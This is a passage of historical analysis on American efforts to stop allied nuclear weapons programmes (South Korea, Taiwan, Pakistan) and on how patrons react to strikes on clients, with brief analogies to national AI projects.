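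The journalist Patrick Tyler argued nearly the opposite in *A Great Wall* (1999), claiming that the Nixon administration was willing to accept a Soviet attack on China in exchange for Moscow's help in Vietnam. Burr calls this thesis controversial. Hyland's memorandum shows that at least one official saw advantages in a strike, but the warnings against collusion and Richardson's speech make it hard to believe that the administration had settled on accepting one. The documents show that the government disliked the idea of an attack and had not decided what it would do about one.

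### Why the Soviet Union did not strike

Before Washington sent its main signals, American specialists already doubted that the Soviet Union would attack the Chinese sites. At a State Department meeting in June, experts on the Soviet Union judged a "surgical strike" unlikely because it could not permanently remove the military threat from China. Analysts later added that Moscow, like Beijing, wanted to avoid a full-scale war. Although they could not see what Soviet leaders were telling each other, their military argument was sound. A raid might have destroyed the known plants, but it would have left the Soviet Union with a hostile neighbour of several hundred million people and a long border to defend.

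China tried to deter a Soviet strike. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told a Pakistani visitor that if the Soviets struck first, China would answer with a war that would "know no boundaries". On 28 August Mao approved an order to mobilise the border provinces, which is translated in Chen and Wilson's *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*. The order was also meant to restore control at home after years of political turmoil, so it is not clear how much of it was aimed at Moscow. Mobilisation could not have protected the Lanzhou plant from bombers, but it made it harder for Soviet leaders to believe that they could bomb the plant and then stop.

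Zhou also negotiated, meeting the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September. Within weeks the two governments agreed to hold border talks, and China dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched". Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, had told Nixon that Moscow was only trying to "scare China stiff" and get it to negotiate. If he was right, the Soviets got what they wanted and had never intended to strike.

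American signals could have influenced Moscow. Richardson spoke six days before Kosygin landed in Beijing, and Soviet leaders may have concluded that an attack would push China towards the United States. But his words were mild, and Stearman had already told Davydov that Washington wanted to stay out. Helms's disclosure probably had more effect, mainly on the Chinese. According to CNA, Beijing had dismissed earlier Soviet threats and began to take them seriously only that summer, when the disclosure made them more credible. If so, the United States helped prevent a strike by frightening China into talks rather than by protecting it.

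Soviet doubts and the Chinese concession therefore explain the outcome better than American deterrence does. Records of the Soviet leaders' discussions that summer could change this judgement, especially if they showed that an attack had been close.

The signals mattered more in Beijing. Zhou told the French ambassador he had noticed that Washington was not trying to worsen the quarrel. In October the United States told China, through Pakistan, that it was withdrawing its destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait. China responded by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. Kissinger made his secret trip to Beijing less than two years later.

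## South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

South Korea and Taiwan both started work on nuclear weapons when they began to doubt that the United States would keep protecting them. De Gaulle had similar doubts and France built a bomb, but South Korea and Taiwan did not, because they depended on Washington for much more than France did. American officials pressed them using reactor loans, fuel supplies, inspectors and eventually warnings about the alliance itself. Both governments gave way, though Taiwan did so several times before its weapons work stopped.

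### Why Park wanted a bomb

South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons predated its doubts about American protection. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) recounts that Syngman Rhee, the country's first president, funded nuclear research in the late 1950s with the distant aim of building a bomb. Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled since a coup in 1961, was a close partner of Washington and sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. In 1970 the Nixon administration nevertheless decided to withdraw a division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park objected strongly, but the troops left in 1971.

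The United States had also reacted cautiously to crises with North Korea. In 1968 the North sent commandos to kill Park and seized an American spy ship, and in 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. The historian Se Young Jang, whose research Burr draws on, thinks the troop withdrawal was a major cause of Park's decision. In her account, he feared that Washington would abandon South Korea if its wider strategy required it. In the early 1970s he set up a secret weapons programme called Project 890.

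Another historian, Lyong Choi, traces the decision to the fall of South Vietnam in April 1975. That date is hard to reconcile with the American intelligence report of January 1975, which concluded that a programme was already under way. South Vietnam's defeat probably made Park more determined to continue.

### How Washington found out

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor is running. A *reprocessing* plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or into bombs. A country with reactors and a reprocessing plant is much closer to a weapon than one with reactors alone. Because the plant also has a civilian use, a government can buy one without admitting that it wants a bomb. South Korea was trying to buy a small reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain.

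In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted South Korea to have nuclear weapons eventually. The embassy had little evidence beyond the Koreans' growing independence in defence and their doubts about American promises. That November Kissinger's aides warned him that President Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. American intelligence thought 1980 was more likely. A French diplomat confirmed to American officials that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan.

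Early in 1975 a CIA officer in Seoul, Richard Lawless, wrote that "something is clearly afoot", according to the National Security Archive (2017). A January report by the intelligence agencies, still secret, estimated that South Korea could acquire nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years. The State Department decided to stop South Korea from acquiring them, and told the embassy in March that a South Korean bomb would destabilise the region.

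Park's need for a foreign supplier did much to expose him, because French and Canadian diplomats knew what he was buying. They could also block the sale.

### Stopping the French plant

The United States first interpreted its nuclear agreement with Seoul as giving it a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors. Lodal and Elliott, two members of the National Security Council staff, called this interpretation "tortured" in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Kissinger, but Seoul had accepted it. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, obtained a similar veto over its own fuel. It also made the sale conditional on South Korea ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea did in April 1975.

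The Wilson Center notes that Seoul did not regard ratification as the end of its military programme, and its talks with France continued.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior French nuclear official, said there was little money in reprocessing plants and that France would accept cancellation of the sale if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs of about $4 million. Lodal and Elliott could not find an acceptable way to pay. Congress would see a direct payment as buying off the French, and the Koreans were already unhappy about cuts in their military aid. Choi and Lee (2024) stress in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that the dispute involved France and Canada as well as South Korea and the United States, and that France had its own commercial interests.

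In the summer of 1975, Kissinger hesitated over a plan from State Department officials, who wondered whether he thought it would put "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally". He approved it after the French and Canadians agreed not to obstruct it.

The strongest threat was the loss of $249 million in American credits, which South Korea wanted for a second nuclear reactor at Kori, on its south-east coast. The responsible committees of Congress had warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul gave up the French plant. This made the threat credible, because the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, could tell the Koreans that Congress would refuse the credits whatever he or Kissinger wanted.

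South Korean officials said they wanted the plant for training and research, and offered to let American inspectors in. They also asked why Washington objected to their small plant when Japan was buying a much larger one from France. A cable in the State Department records describes their "loss of face" and their resentment of American "arm-twisting". Sneider replied that Japan did not border the demilitarised zone, and that Washington had to think about how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react.

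In October the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, told the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs. Hahm admitted the point was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel. But on 23 October the acting foreign minister told Sneider cancellation was impossible at that stage.

#### The options in November 1975

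Philip Habib and Winston Lord, two senior State Department officials, then sent Kissinger a list of options. They thought Park was partly bluffing and expected Washington to give in (Habib and Lord 1975, *Korean Reprocessing*).

| Option | Main drawback the officials saw |
|---|---|
| Accept the plant, with American access and limits on plutonium | Seoul could later abandon the limits, and American troops might have to stay indefinitely to discourage it |
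| Ask Park for a delay of two or three years, hinting that Washington understood his interest in a bomb | It would seem to approve the weapons programme and would invite blackmail over troop withdrawals |
| Ask for a delay of five years, without the hint | Park would have less reason to agree |
| Press harder for cancellation, with Canada's help, and threaten to withdraw the reactor credits | South Korea might buy its reactors from France instead |
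| Do the same, and also ask France to consider cancelling | It could damage relations with Paris |

Sneider favoured the second option because he thought Washington had to address Park's security fears. Habib and Lord rejected it and recommended pressing for cancellation, with an unconditional delay in reserve so that Park could back down without humiliation. Their plan ruled out breaking existing contracts or making "threats to our political and security relationship". But Sneider was still to tell the Koreans that cancellation was very important to the whole relationship, which an anxious government could easily have heard as a threat.

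One State Department bureau questioned how far the United States could go. It pointed out that the evidence was ambiguous, that Park might only be preparing a capability to use later, and that South Korea had ratified the treaty and the plant was compatible with peaceful aims. Kissinger still chose stronger opposition on 2 December, while travelling in China with President Ford.

The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that Sneider then asked the Koreans whether they were ready to risk their partnership with the United States in politics and security as well as in nuclear energy. The talks with France ended in January 1976, according to a 1978 CIA report reviewed in Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Seoul's diplomatic files also show that Park dropped the plan early in 1976 because of strong American opposition (Yoon 2008, *Park Sought to Develop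 Nuclear Weapons*). Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

South Korea's nuclear weapons programme continued after the French contract collapsed in January 1976. In May, according to Oberdorfer, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the whole range of its relations with Seoul if it insisted on nuclear weapons. This was the bluntest threat of the affair. Park formally suspended the programme in December.

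Some nuclear work continued even then. Park may still have wanted the option of a bomb, particularly after Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 determined to withdraw more American troops. Historians usually date the end of the programme to the early 1980s. By then Park's intelligence chief had murdered him, and the new military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, was seeking Ronald Reagan's support.

### Taiwan's research reactor

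After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Chiang Kai-shek concluded that American nuclear forces might not be enough to protect Taiwan, and Taiwan began a nuclear weapons programme under military control at the new Chungshan Institute. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) traces his conclusion to the concern that the United States might think twice about coming to Taiwan's aid once China could threaten a nuclear war.

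Taiwan first planned to buy a reactor from the West German company Siemens. In 1967 the State Department declined to block the sale because the reactor would be under international inspection. The deal failed, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, persuaded him that a bomb would cost too much and lead to a confrontation with Washington. In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt research reactor of the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. Taiwan's reactor began operating in 1973.

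Taiwan then needed a way to extract the plutonium. The Nixon administration had refused to sell it a reprocessing plant in 1969, and in 1972 Taiwan turned to a German firm, Uhde. American diplomats objected in Taipei, Bonn and Brussels. They told Taipei that buying the plant could put its civilian reactors at risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been under pressure to end its contacts with Taiwan since Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations, and the constant inspection a reprocessing plant needed might force it to do so. The German foreign ministry made Uhde withdraw in February 1973, and Taiwan gave up the purchase. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr 1999) reconstructs these events, which leave open whether Taipei was yielding to Washington or had simply lost its supplier.

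#### The demands of 1976 to 1978

In 1974 the CIA judged that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a bomb after about five years. That summer the United States removed its nuclear weapons from the island as part of the military reduction it had promised Beijing, which must have made a bomb seem more useful to Taiwan's government.

By 1976 American officials had what they considered conclusive evidence that Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) was secretly trying to obtain reprocessing technology. In September Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island, and the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised to stop all activities related to it. But within months the State Department learned that INER was in contact with a Dutch firm about the same technology (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese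 Bomb during 1970s*).

American experts inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites in January 1977. Soon afterwards an official, probably an IAEA inspector, told the Americans of an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that the agency's safeguards did not cover. Somebody could have used it to remove fuel, although inspectors had found no sign that anyone had. In March the State Department demanded that Taiwan place all its nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States, end work that could lead to weapons material, suspend operation of the reactor, send its plutonium to America, and avoid any activity that Washington decided could help to make a bomb.

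Chiang accepted in April. Taiwan shut the reactor and closed the "hot laboratory", where INER could have separated small amounts of plutonium. Only a few INER officials knew why the reactor had stopped, and the rest heard that it was undergoing routine maintenance. The reactor restarted in 1978 under American conditions.

That summer an American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment at the Chungshan Institute, whose director had not wanted them to visit. Unger brought another protest to Chiang, who was by then president, and had never seen him so annoyed. Chiang said that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But he gave a firmer promise than before, declaring that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of making a nuclear weapon. He also repeated a 1976 offer to let American scientists work long-term in Taiwan's nuclear programme,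 so that they could see for themselves what it was doing.

#### The shutdown of 1988

Washington recognised Beijing on 1 January 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. American embassy staff noticed that month that some officials in Taipei wanted to keep their nuclear options open. One told a defence symposium that Taiwan need not keep its nuclear promise "strictly and suffer".

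In 1987 Taiwan began building another small reprocessing facility, while the United States was arranging to remove the reactor's used fuel. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, had been passing information to the CIA. In January 1988 the CIA secretly took him and his family out of the country during a holiday. According to Farley, Chang's information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments.

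American officials visited INER soon afterwards and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the cell and shut the reactor for good. Chiang had died that month, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, signed a new pledge not to conduct weapons research. Taiwan also handed over the heavy water that the reactor needed, and by the end of 1988 American officials were no longer seriously worried.

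### The danger of an attack from Beijing

American officials considered how China might react to a Taiwanese bomb. In November 1972 the CIA estimated that a bomb might provoke Beijing instead of deterring it. The next month, a State Department memorandum warned that a Taiwanese nuclear capability would strain American relations with China and increase the risk of a Chinese confrontation with Taiwan. Burr thinks the strain on relations mattered more, because Nixon and Ford were determined to improve them. He adds that, at worst, a crisis over the programme would have tested the American guarantee to Taiwan.

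The defence treaty covered the island, including INER, so a Chinese raid on the reactor would have been an attack on territory the United States had promised to help defend. Closing the laboratory first, as President Carter wanted, meant that he would not have to respond to a raid by either going to war with a country he was about to recognise or breaking a treaty that was still in force.

In October 1976 Chinese diplomats in Washington criticised the United States for supposedly helping Taiwan's nuclear work. An American official found the remarks "perturbing", though Burr suspects they were only a routine protest. None of the records he describes contains a Chinese threat to attack. American demands became much harsher a few months later, but the inspectors' discoveries explain this better than the Chinese complaint does.

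Taiwan also seems to have considered the risk of sabotage. According to Farley, it wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months of deciding to, presumably too quickly for either China or the United States to stop it. An AI project that hid its progress until the last months would have the same reason to worry about both its protector and its rival.

In South Korea's case, Lodal and Elliott warned that China and the Soviet Union might see a nuclear threat to their own territory and that North Korea would ask its allies for a similar capability. Habib and Lord expected the other great powers to want the United States to restrain Seoul. Neither memorandum predicted an attack.

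#### Letting a rival do it

None of the options that Habib and Lord gave Kissinger involved letting China, the Soviet Union or North Korea destroy the South Korean programme, or threatening Seoul with that possibility. Burr's two collections on Taiwan contain no such proposal either. This doesn't prove that nobody made one, because many of the relevant papers are still secret, including the January 1975 intelligence report on South Korea and the text of some American protests to Taiwan. But American officials had been willing to put such ideas in writing before, as in 1963, when they drafted plans for joint air strikes with the Soviet Union on China's nuclear sites.

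The difference arose because Washington had few means other than force of stopping Mao, whereas it could stop Park by refusing a loan. A patron with this much influence over an ally has little reason to want a rival to bomb the ally's program. An attack on South Korea would also have endangered the roughly 40,000 American troops still there, and the attacker could not have been sure that they would stay out of the fighting.

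American officials separated the protection of the country from the protection of its nuclear programme, though no one had asked them to defend the programme. The November 1975 plan opposed South Korea's reprocessing plant but left the US commitment to defend the country unchanged. Six months later, Rumsfeld's warning linked the two again by offering continued protection in return for giving up the programme, which Paris or Tokyo might find alarming. Washington was harsher with Taiwan. It was preparing to end its formal promise to defend the island while demanding that Taiwan give up the weapon meant to replace that promise.

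### The theory of alliance coercion

In a 2015 article on West Germany, Gene Gerzhoy argued that American protection had not removed Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons, because German leaders feared that the Americans might leave. Political scientists had previously assumed that allies under American protection gave up nuclear weapons because they felt safe. Gerzhoy attributed West Germany's restraint to alliance coercion, in this case the threat that the United States would withdraw its military protection if West Germany sought its own weapons. Kennedy had mentioned the possibility of withdrawal to a British minister in 1962, and West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

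Gerzhoy set two conditions for a patron's threat to succeed. The ally must depend on the patron for its defence, and it must believe that it will keep the patron's protection if it complies. A small calculation, which is not Gerzhoy's, shows why the second condition matters.

Let *a* be an ally's estimate of the chance that it will lose protection if it continues its programme, and *b* its estimate if it stops. Let *P* be the value of protection and *B* the value of the programme. The ally stops if (*a* − *b*) × *P* is greater than *B*. With *P* at 100 and *B* at 30, an ally that expects a 60% risk if it continues and a 10% risk if it stops will stop, because 50 is more than 30. If it thinks the patron is 50% likely to leave even if it stops, the difference falls to 10 and it will continue. The threat is as severe as before, but stopping now does little to reduce the risk. An ally that expects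 to be alone also values the programme more, which makes it even less likely to stop.

In a 2014 article on the "secret success" of sanctions, Nicholas Miller argued that they rarely stop a nuclear programme that is already running. They mainly discourage countries that depend on the United States from starting one, so successful threats leave little trace. The threat became credible only in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory fairly well, since both began before those laws existed. Taiwan's return to reprocessing in 1987 is harder for Miller to explain. Taiwan depended heavily on the United States and knew about the sanctions, though it may have hoped that so small a facility would escape notice.

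Alexander Lanoszka was more sceptical about threats to end the alliance. In *Atomic Assurance* (2018) he concluded that an ally's reliance on American money and technology is more useful than such threats for ending a nuclear weapons programme. He also concluded that preventing an ally from starting a programme is easier than stopping one, and that American troops stationed in the ally's territory do most to make protection believable.

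#### Which threat worked

The timing in South Korea gives some support to both Gerzhoy and Lanoszka. Park gave up the French plant when the clearest American threat was about reactor loans and references to security were still vague, as Lanoszka would expect. He suspended the weapons programme only after Rumsfeld had put the whole relationship in question, as Gerzhoy would expect. The order of events cannot prove that either threat was decisive, and by the time he did so, the loss of the plant had already made a bomb much harder to build.

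Taiwan's final abandonment of its nuclear weapons programme in 1988 supports Lanoszka's argument, because the defence treaty had ended eight years earlier and Washington could no longer threaten to withdraw from it. The United States still sold Taiwan weapons and was the main supplier of enriched uranium for its power stations, and it could have stopped supplying either.

Other suppliers also limited what both allies could do. If France had insisted on its contract, Park could have bought French reactors too, and the threat to the Kori loan would have mattered much less. Habib and Lord worried about this. American threats worked partly because Canada, France and West Germany did not undercut them. Washington would need the same cooperation to stop an allied AI project with export controls on chips or models, unless nobody else could supply them.

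### Whether threats make the fear worse

Park started his nuclear weapons programme because he feared that the United States would abandon South Korea, so an American threat to leave could have confirmed his fear. Some American officials saw this difficulty at the time. Lodal and Elliott told Kissinger that even if the United States stopped the French plant, "the basic incentives" for a South Korean bomb would remain, and Seoul could look for another supplier or build its own plant later. Kissinger seems to have had a similar worry. In a memorandum released by the National Security Archive, State Department officials replied that the programme itself endangered the alliance because it could weaken American domestic support for defending South Korea. An ally's preparations for abandonment can therefore make its patron more likely to leave.

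Habib and Lord warned that if Washington appeared to accept Park's nuclear ambitions, he could use them to keep American troops in South Korea. Park had said that his need for a bomb depended on American guarantees, which explained his ambitions but also served as a bargaining position.

The record after 1976 partly supports the objection. Carter's planned troop withdrawal from South Korea was not a punishment for nuclear work, and nothing Park did about reactors could have prevented it. Some South Korean nuclear work continued during those years. Taiwan's position was worse because the United States ended the treaty for the sake of relations with Beijing, even though Chiang had accepted every American demand. Unger had warned in 1977 that Taiwan's conduct would probably depend on how secure it felt. In Gerzhoy's terms, the threat of abandonment was no longer conditional, and Taiwan went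 back to reprocessing within a decade.

Gerzhoy would answer that such cases call for better assurances, not weaker threats. Lanoszka's work suggests that troops are the assurance allies believe most readily, and Carter wanted to remove them from South Korea. The United States had almost no reassurance left to offer Taiwan apart from arms sales, and relied on close monitoring. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, calls the controls imposed in the 1970s essential to stopping the renewed work a decade later. By then American inspectors knew the site, Taipei had made many written promises that Washington could hold it to, and the deputy director was on Washington's side.

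## Pakistan, North Korea and Iran

Pakistan, North Korea and Iran faced possible strikes, whereas nobody was threatening to bomb South Korea's or Taiwan's laboratories when American officials pressed them to give up their nuclear plans. In 1984 the CIA thought India might soon attack Pakistan's uranium plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Washington wanted to limit the plant's output but needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan. Later, China had to consider a possible American strike on North Korea, and Russia and China saw Israel and the United States bomb Iran.

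### Kahuta, 1984

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States armed the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. It could hardly have done this without General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler. His scientists were enriching uranium at Kahuta, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of this isotope, most power reactors need up to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Zia said the work was for research and reactor fuel.

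The National Security Archive lists the four limits that President Reagan set when he met Zia in the Oval Office on 7 December 1982. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel outside them. The limits did not cover enrichment, so the plant at Kahuta could keep running.

McManis (1984), in *Monthly Warning and Forecast Meetings for July 1984*, called an Indian strike on Pakistan "a near-term possibility". David McManis, the official who alerted the CIA's director to coming crises, expected a strike to bring Pakistani attacks on India's nuclear plants and probably a full-scale war, and he thought Washington might get very little warning. The best American estimate was that Pakistan needed at least two more years to make enough material for weapons. But advisers to Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister,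 had apparently told her that Pakistan had enough for a few bombs or soon would. India might therefore have attacked because of an estimate the Americans thought was wrong.

The warning became public in September. A CIA official mentioned a possible strike to senators at a secret briefing, and ABC News reported their alarm the next morning, according to a transcript in the CIA document *DCI's Thursday Evening Meeting with Bud McFarlane* (1984). A senior CIA source denied having warned that an attack was imminent. Part of the scare arose because cloud had kept a satellite from spotting two squadrons of Indian fighter-bombers where they should have been, according to reports cited in Claiborne's Washington Post dispatch from New Delhi, *U.S. Official Holds Talks in India on Aid Row* (1984). But McManis had written his warning weeks earlier, so the clouds do not explain the whole episode.

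#### Using the Indian threat

According to Burr's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015), senior officials saw a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work and ending the security relationship, and thought either would be a serious defeat. Reagan's staff hoped to use the Indian threat to avoid both. Their papers for a White House meeting on 31 August are in the Reagan Library's *0094 31 August 1984* (1984), a partly censored folder. In one set of talking points, they asked whether Zia was worried enough about Soviet pressure and a possible Indian strike, which Washington could tell him about, to take steps towards safeguards. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, wrote that Zia first had to be convinced of the Indian threat.

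In return, the United States might give Zia a visible sign of support. The staff suggested leasing him Hawkeye radar planes or temporarily sending AWACS, a larger American radar plane, and hoped this would also help with India. An annex on military cooperation warned that American fighter aircraft were riskier, because India might see them as a change in the regional balance and ask the Soviet Union for similar help.

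Reagan's advisers disagreed about threatening Zia. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, wanted to treat enrichment above 5% like the activities Reagan had ruled out in 1982, and to say explicitly that it would end American aid. He argued that vaguer language might lead Zia to think he could stockpile weapons and keep receiving aid, when Congress would certainly cut it off. Other officials wanted to keep their options open.

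On 12 September Reagan wrote to Zia that he appreciated Zia's assurance that Pakistan would keep uranium enrichment below 5%. He said that going higher "would have the same significance" as the activities they had already discussed, and the same implications for the security relationship, but he did not say that aid would end.

Officials also drafted talking points for the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, to use when he delivered the letter. He was to say that India would probably attack at some point, and that the United States was ready to "discourage or help deter such action as you move toward safeguards". Burr calls this close to a security guarantee, but it is unclear whether Hinton ever made the offer. In return for protection, Pakistan would have had to accept inspectors at Kahuta, which would have made the plant much harder to use for a bomb.

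#### "We will not be neutral"

In public, Hinton was less precise. After his speech in Lahore on 10 October, someone asked whether the United States could come to Pakistan's aid before an attacker wiped it out. According to the transcript that Claiborne quotes, Hinton said he could not give a categorical assurance. He said the United States would want to respond very quickly to a threat from the west, apparently meaning the Soviet Union and Afghanistan. If the threat came from the east, meaning India, "we will not be neutral" in a case of flagrant aggression. He said the United States could and would do all kinds of things, but whether they would work or arrive in time was "a very complex equation".

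India protested strongly. The American embassy in New Delhi thought the Indians had misinterpreted Hinton, but his remarks also dismayed officials in the State Department. Indian officials already suspected that someone in Washington had leaked the story of an Indian strike to help get Pakistan's $3.2 billion aid package through Congress.

Hinton had warned India without making a commitment to Pakistan. He did not say what the United States would do, and he left open whether a raid on a single plant would count as flagrant aggression. His government does not seem to have decided either question. The next day Reagan signed the White House's *U.S. Policy Towards India and Pakistan* (1984), a directive that told officials to plan what to do if India struck Pakistan's nuclear facilities. It also said that efforts to discourage the Pakistani programme would mean little without substantial military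 aid.

Rumours went further than Hinton had. A Pakistani newspaper reported that Reagan had offered Zia a "nuclear umbrella", a promise to protect Pakistan with American nuclear weapons, and American officials denied it. In November Pakistan's foreign secretary, Niaz Naik, told visiting senators that Hinton had mentioned one. Hinton, who was in the room, denied it, and another Pakistani diplomat said there had been a misunderstanding. Such misunderstandings are easy when an ally is frightened and its patron only hints at protection.

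#### How it ended

In his reply of 7 November, Zia denied any intention of making a bomb and did not mention the 5% limit. In March 1985 the administration nevertheless told Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder air defence missiles. By June 1986 Adelman had concluded that Zia had lied about the limit, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

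From 1985 American law barred aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Reagan did so for the rest of his term, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, continued until October 1990, twenty months after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Bush then concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

India never attacked Kahuta. Hinton's warning may have helped, but India had other reasons to hold back, above all the danger to its own nuclear plants. Gandhi's bodyguards also murdered her on 31 October, three weeks after Hinton spoke. In 1988 India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

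### Shelter and tacit bargains

The political scientist Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) distinguishes four ways states try to get nuclear weapons. A state can hedge by keeping the option open, sprint for a bomb, hide the work, or seek a major power's protection, which Narang calls *sheltered pursuit*. Sheltered pursuit suits a state that others could stop by force or pressure, but that a major power finds too useful to punish. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of Narang's later book, gives Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as an example. Another review, from NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the American military's National Defense University, names Israel and North Korea as the other two examples. It stresses that such protection is temporary and that the weaker state can gain surprising leverage over its protector.

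In *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) concluded from declassified documents and interviews that the United States was less tolerant of the Israeli, South African and Pakistani nuclear programs than its reputation suggests. They found that it tried to stop all three countries from getting nuclear weapons and, when that failed, made deals to prevent them from testing, declaring or assembling weapons, or passing nuclear materials to others.

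A review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes the deals as turning a "blind eye" as long as nobody tested. Senator John Glenn suggested much the same to Pakistani officials in November 1984 by comparing their programme to Israel's, which had stopped short of a test.

These accounts are more compatible than they look. Rabinowitz and Miller mainly describe what Washington wanted, and Narang what Pakistan could get away with. In 1984 American officials pressed Zia about enrichment but did not impose the penalties they had discussed. They mostly protected Pakistan from American sanctions. They also sold it weapons that would have made an Indian raid riskier, but there is no evidence that they promised to fight for Kahuta. If Washington needed France badly enough for some other purpose, it might tolerate a French AI project in the same way, for as long as the need lasted.

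### North Korea, 2017

China and North Korea, which fought on the same side in the Korean War, signed a mutual defence treaty in 1961. If another state attacks one of them and it is at war as a result, the treaty commits the other to give it immediate military help. China has no other treaty of this kind.

In April 2017 an American aircraft carrier group was heading for the region, and many people feared that North Korea was about to conduct its sixth nuclear test. On 22 April the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in an editorial that if the United States carried out a surgical strike on the North's nuclear facilities, China should respond only through diplomacy. But if American and South Korean troops invaded to overthrow the regime, China should intervene by force. The newspaper also called for China to cut its oil supplies to the North drastically after another nuclear test,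 according to CCAS's *China-North Korea*.

The advice about a surgical strike was hard to reconcile with the treaty. *NK-China chasm grows* (2017), an editorial published the next day in South Korea's Korea Times, pointed out that China was supposed to defend North Korea against an outside attack. China might have argued that a brief raid was not a war, but North Korea would hardly have accepted that.

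The Global Times returned to the subject in August, after President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and Pyongyang threatened to fire missiles towards the American island of Guam. The newspaper wrote that China should make clear that it "will stay neutral" if North Korea first launched missiles that threatened American soil and the United States retaliated (Firstpost's *China should be 'neutral' if North Korea strikes US*). But if the United States and South Korea struck and tried to overthrow the regime, "China will prevent them from doing so" (Newser's *China to N. Korea*). Neither condition covered an American first strike that destroyed nuclear sites but left the regime in place, a case the newspaper had discussed in April.

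#### Whether the paper spoke for Beijing

The People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, publishes the Global Times. Morris (2017) reported in *Editorial Signals China Won't Back North Korean Aggression* that observers took the August editorial as a message from China's leaders. The Korea Times called the paper a government mouthpiece, while Newser noted that it was not an official one. In April the government itself said only that military force could not resolve the tension, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China warns against 'military force' to ease North Korean tensions* (2017). In August it again called for calm, according to Tempo's *Chinese Paper*.

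The editorials therefore show that the party was willing to let a state newspaper say such things, which is weaker evidence than a statement by the foreign ministry. This may also have been useful to Beijing, which could warn Washington and Pyongyang through the newspaper without committing itself.

Drawing the line at the regime fits what outsiders knew of Chinese policy. Susan Shirk, an American specialist on China who taught in Beijing that spring, wrote in ChinaFile that the government still feared the collapse of Kim Jong Un's regime more than his nuclear weapons, although she had found that many Chinese experts and members of the public now wanted to cut Pyongyang off. The United States did not strike North Korea that year, so China never had to show whether it would follow the newspaper's advice.

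### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and American aircraft then bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran came under attack again in 2026. Russia and China condemned the June attacks and called for a ceasefire, but neither went to war for Iran in 2025 or 2026. It is harder to know whether they helped in secret, for example by sharing intelligence or supplying parts.

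Neither Russia nor China had a duty to defend Iran. China had no defence treaty with it. Russia had signed a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Treaty with Iran on 17 January 2025, and its first article, which Iran Watch's *Treaty on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* reproduces, refers to strengthening cooperation in security and defence. But the clause on aggression, as TASS quotes it, only requires that if one country is attacked, the other give "no military or other assistance to an aggressor" that would help the aggression continue, and try to have the dispute settled under the UN Charter.

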